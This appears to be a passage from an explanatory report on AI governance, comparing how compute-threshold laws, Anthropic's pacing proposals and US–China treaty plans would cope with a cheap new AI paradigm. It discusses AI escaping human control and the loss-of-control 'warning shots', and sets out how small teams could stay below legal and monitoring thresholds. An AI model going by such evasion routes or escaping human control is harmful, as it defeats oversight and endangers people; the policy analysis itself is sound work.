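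By early December the incident had produced no new binding federal law. Legislators had begun work on the existing state safety laws before it happened. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York had already adopted its law, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's governor signed a similar law in July, too soon for it to have been a response to the Hugging Face incident. The FTC could compel companies to answer questions under powers it already had. Legislators proposed new legal powers after the incident, but none had been enacted.

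Four and a half months is a short time for legislation, and even the quick response to the ozone hole took two years. But if models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it grows about 2.4-fold in four and a half months. OpenAI made real changes to its own practices within weeks, but it can reverse them, and its training pause did not stop it from finishing GPT-6 Astra, which is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol.

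### Does anyone have to be hurt?

In the experience of the AI researcher David Scott Krueger, concern about AI has grown steadily for more than 15 years and very fast since the start of 2026. He thinks most people care about the danger but aren't paying attention or don't understand it, and that public statements and incidents short of a mass-casualty disaster can change that. Job losses could also create the political will to stop AI, even without a loss of control. Some people quietly hope for a disaster that kills enough people to move governments but leaves most of the world unharmed, a hope Krueger calls grim and thinks is mistaken.

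Krueger mainly argues that people compare AI with the wrong problems. Politicians could usually wait for a disaster before acting on other risks, because their own lives weren't at stake. An AI that escaped human control could kill them too, so if they understood this, they would treat the risk like a possible war. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had exploded one.

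That comparison supports his argument less than it seems to, because governments first responded to the atomic bomb by building it, and limits came decades later. Yudkowsky adds that nuclear bombs didn't make their owners rich, whereas AI produces more and more wealth until, at some unknown point, it becomes uncontrollable. A politician who understands the danger may still want a little more of the wealth first. One reader also doubted that people come to believe in such a danger through logic, and thought they would need something visceral, though a vivid fictional scenario might be enough.

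The events of 2026 support Krueger's claim that attention can grow without deaths. Legislators from both parties proposed controls after an incident that caused no physical injuries, and more than a thousand people who work on building AI asked for a way to slow it down. But he has yet to show that attention leads to rules in time. Although Cruz and Klobuchar had an alarmed public and several bills to draw on, they couldn't agree on a text before the election.

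Researchers can do some of the preparation before the next warning. *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes a framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI and reporting them to policymakers. Such a system might have helped people connect the earlier incidents sooner. It would be harder to use for a new AI paradigm, because nobody yet knows which small failures to look for, and those developing the paradigm might not report them.

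## Which rules and agreements work on each path?

Most of today's laws about dangerous AI use training compute or company revenue to define which developers they cover, because legislators expected the danger to come from rich companies with huge data centres. That expectation is sensible on the continuous path. But if AGI needs a breakthrough, the first dangerous system could use thousands of times less compute than the threshold at which these laws apply.

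### How present laws decide whom they cover

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. It must also test the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft.

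California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ calculations, including those for later fine-tuning. Developers above that threshold must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those that also earned more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will apply the same revenue figure from January 2027 and require incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

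A safety framework describes how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, might need stronger safeguards before release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that a federal law also require regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

These rules suit the continuous path well. At the 2025 price used in the earlier estimate for Byrnes's scenario, 10²⁶ calculations would cost about $67 million, which few companies can afford. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff in total, and that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Models also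 improve gradually enough that a test of this year's model gives some warning about next year's.

A fixed compute threshold still becomes outdated. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, after three years a model trained with just under the threshold can do what once took 27 times as much compute. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, and a California state department must recommend updates each year to the definitions in the state's law.

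Legislators can act quickly, but often don't. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply four years and four months later, in August 2025. Negotiators added the compute threshold after ChatGPT had made LLMs famous. In California, a state senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and it took effect a year later, although the governor had vetoed a stricter bill from the same senator in 2024. Byrnes allows for at most two years' notice, which would be enough for California's timetable but not for the EU's.

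### A cheap breakthrough under the same rules

Byrnes's guess about training compute comes to roughly 2 × 10²² calculations, or about $13,000 worth. Suppose a small company trains such a system on ten data-centre chips:

| Rule | What brings a developer under it | How the small company escapes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ calculations | Its training run is 500 times too small |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Its training run is 5,000 times too small |
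| RAISE Act | $500 million in revenue | It has nothing to sell yet |
| Safety frameworks | A worrying result in the company's own tests | It may have no framework, and its AI may keep learning after a test |
| Tracking of data centres | Thousands of chips in one place | It has ten |

The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities or number of users. But the Commission would have to know about the model, and the Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a product goes on the market. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive during that earlier stage.

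A large company that made the same discovery might also escape some of the rules. California's framework requirement applies to a company's models above the compute threshold, so a model trained with very little compute could fall outside it, even at OpenAI. Start-ups looking for a new paradigm, such as LeCun's, can also raise a lot of money and stay below a revenue threshold, because investment doesn't count as revenue.

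Byrnes expects that once people know how to build the new AI, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks knowing where every giant data centre is and what code it runs would help governments only slightly. To act earlier, they would have to regulate researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results. He calls that "a hell of an ask", and thinks it is so unlikely that even discussing it is a waste of time.

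Byrnes also worries that campaigns against AI help the people doing the most dangerous research. The campaigns mostly attack LLMs, so a researcher who wants to replace LLMs can claim to be on the same side. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says almost everyone he can think of who does such research already describes it with safety-related words such as "controllability" or "robustness". He believes most of them are sincere, and expects them to convince regulators as they have convinced themselves. He still supports teaching people about AI's dangers, provided the message isn't only about LLMs.

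This pessimism depends on the new AI needing very little compute. If the first version were as inefficient as Greenblatt expects, and training took a thousand times as much compute as Byrnes guesses, it would need 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is over the EU's line but only a fifth of California's. But if the compute needed for training then fell by a factor of three each year, later versions would drop below the EU's line in about eight months.

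One commenter on *AI 2040*, a plan for an international slowdown, doubts that small laboratories will find a cheap route to superintelligence, arguing that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' results support a similar figure for LLMs, but it may not hold for a different kind of algorithm. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that research on algorithms currently needs a lot of compute for experiments. As long as it does, limits on compute also slow the search for new algorithms.

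### Pacing the leading companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps for pacing AI. In the first, each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so the evaluators can check its training process as well as its finished models. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step and has begun working with evaluators.

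*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines principles for a US law, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait and may lengthen it. The company is also delaying a major training run by six weeks.

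Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how long these measures would delay AI progress. A 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if it applied throughout takeoff. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. All these estimates are middle values from very wide ranges.

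On the breakthrough path, the evaluators would be more useful than the waiting period because they could notice an unusual method inside a company before it became a product. The waiting period would slow AI's contribution to finding or improving such a method, but if Byrnes is right, people could finish the work quickly without AI. Neither measure would affect a small company outside the leading group.

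Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest four options for the US government:

- It could temporarily ban improvements to the most advanced models.
- It could make companies spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish.
- It could let them use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
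- It could set a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would check.

The second option would leave a company 5% of its compute for everything else. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, that would have been about 85,000 H100-equivalents. That limit would severely restrict LLM training, but it would still allow thousands of times more compute than Byrnes thinks a new paradigm needs.

A limit on risk would cover any method a regulated company used. Lifland and colleagues consider it the best option if done well, but they think it would be hard to carry out because assessors would have to judge dangers that nobody can measure reliably. Their example limit, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, would add up to about 11% over a year.

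### Agreements between governments

Plan A, the proposal in *AI 2040*, is a deal between the United States and China. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country would regulate its own companies and prevent AI from rapidly automating AI research. Companies would publish what they do in data centres that train leading models. If the deal collapsed, each country could disable computing power that the other had built under it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the plan in July, and Rodriguez and Cox summarise it in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

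Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The checking equipment would add roughly 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes auditing that would let each side account for at least 98.5% of the other's chips. On the continuous path this would probably be enough, because a secret project with the remaining chips would fall behind. But 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and 1.5% of them is 240,000. If a breakthrough made ten chips enough to train a superintelligence, the unaccounted-for chips could supply 24,000 teams.

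Plan A handles new methods by making research public. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* says the aim is to learn which methods are frightening and then not use them. Openness also gives companies less reason to race for discoveries, since they couldn't keep them secret. But if someone finds a method that works on ten chips, publishing it would let anyone with ten chips use it.

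One commenter on *AI 2040*, citing Byrnes, wants criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge, security clearances for researchers, and Chinese officials working inside American laboratories. Another replies that the American and Chinese governments would then both know any highly efficient method and could run it without telling each other. A defender of the *AI 2040* plan adds that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

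*AI 2040 transparency plan* also considers publishing research with the sensitive parts removed, keeping algorithms secret, and banning AI research that uses a lot of compute. Compliance with the ban would be easiest to check, but the ban would miss a method that needs very little compute.

Plan A would also allow data centres to keep growing. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, cites Tom Davidson's criticism that this stock of chips is "dry tinder", because developers could quickly switch it to capability research if the rules broke down. One variant would limit compute more and algorithms less. On the breakthrough path, that would leave less hardware available for a new method but give researchers more freedom to find one.

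Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which *AI 2040* calls Plan S, is much stricter. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Countries would have 120 days to move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, into declared facilities. The halt could last for decades.

The treaty also restricts research into more efficient training methods, better AI chips, and ways of training that would avoid monitoring. The restrictions can extend to brain-inspired AI and other alternatives to machine learning if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence. Each country would need an agency to enforce the rules, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

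Byrnes's training run would be about twice the size at which Scher and colleagues' treaty requires approval. Inspectors would allow only known methods, so a law-abiding team would have to stop. A team that ignored the law could do the training in about 15 days on 16 unmonitored H100s, going by Scher and colleagues' estimate of chip performance. They admit that the treaty "would not be robust" to the success of paradigms that need much less compute, and that a few researchers with ordinary hardware would be hard to detect. Governments would also have to recognise a promising paradigm early enough to restrict it.

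| Plan | New methods inside leading companies | New methods elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposals | Evaluators could notice them | Mostly not covered |
| US options from Lifland and colleagues | A risk limit would cover them, but compute limits would barely slow a cheap one | Not covered |
| Plan A | Governments could see them and agree to ban them | Hard to see if they use few chips |
| Plan S | Banned if they would bring superintelligence closer | Also banned, but hard to detect |

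### What restraint costs

Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could use controls on compute to prevent catastrophically dangerous AI for at least a few years. The main weakness of these controls is progress in algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years. A project with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. A breakthrough that cut the compute needed a thousandfold would remove the leader's advantage in both cases at once.

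Governments might try to prevent this by watching researchers. But Carlsmith thinks any system thorough enough to rule out secret work on algorithms would be much more frightening than one that only tracked chips. Such a system could help a government control its citizens. An international agency might also gain dangerous power if it ran AI development, and democracies that slowed down could lose their lead over authoritarian states.

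Rival countries would also find it hard to decide when to allow the next model, because reviewers would need to see how it works and might pass the details to their own governments. On the continuous path, a rival would still need a large data centre to use those details. The details of a paradigm that needs little computing power would be far more valuable to steal, because a rival could use them without a large data centre.

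Delay has a downside even if everyone obeys the rules, because safe superintelligence might prevent deaths and other disasters. Carlsmith assumes that about 0.75% of people die each year and that other threats, such as nuclear war, carry a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects the first few years to achieve this easily. This expectation is more convincing if researchers can spend those years studying the kind of AI that will become dangerous.

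Carlsmith also thinks cooperation between two countries may be easier than people assume. Suppose a country faces a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival races, the country has a reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, so a sensible government would hold back as well.

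This works much less well with thousands of groups. If 10,000 groups could build the AI, and each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Restraint on the breakthrough path is therefore much more likely to succeed before the method becomes widely known.

### Measures that help on both paths

Several useful measures don't depend on how much compute an AI needs. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists some that Anthropic has proposed as federal rules, including incident reports, whistleblower protection and the power to block risky models. Legislators could apply these to any AI with certain dangerous abilities, whatever it cost to train. They could also let evaluators inside large companies examine small experiments, and require companies to tell the evaluators if a new method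 learned far more than an LLM from the same compute.

Liability for harm already applies to small companies. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants to keep it alongside new regulation, because neither is enough alone. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful about harms they could be sued for, though nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Amodei also wants federal law to let states adopt stricter rules in most areas. That freedom would be valuable if a new paradigm appeared, since California has shown that a state can pass a law and bring it into force within a year.

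An agency with expert staff and the power to change thresholds quickly could save part of that year. On the continuous path, it would lower the compute threshold as algorithms improved. After a breakthrough, it could replace the threshold with a different test. Better security for hospitals and power grids would also help against attackers using any kind of AI.

Researchers who make an alarming discovery, even in a small team, need somewhere to report it before they publish. Szilard had no such place in 1939. Plan S would have each country set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries of restricted methods. Governments could do this without agreeing to the rest of the treaty.
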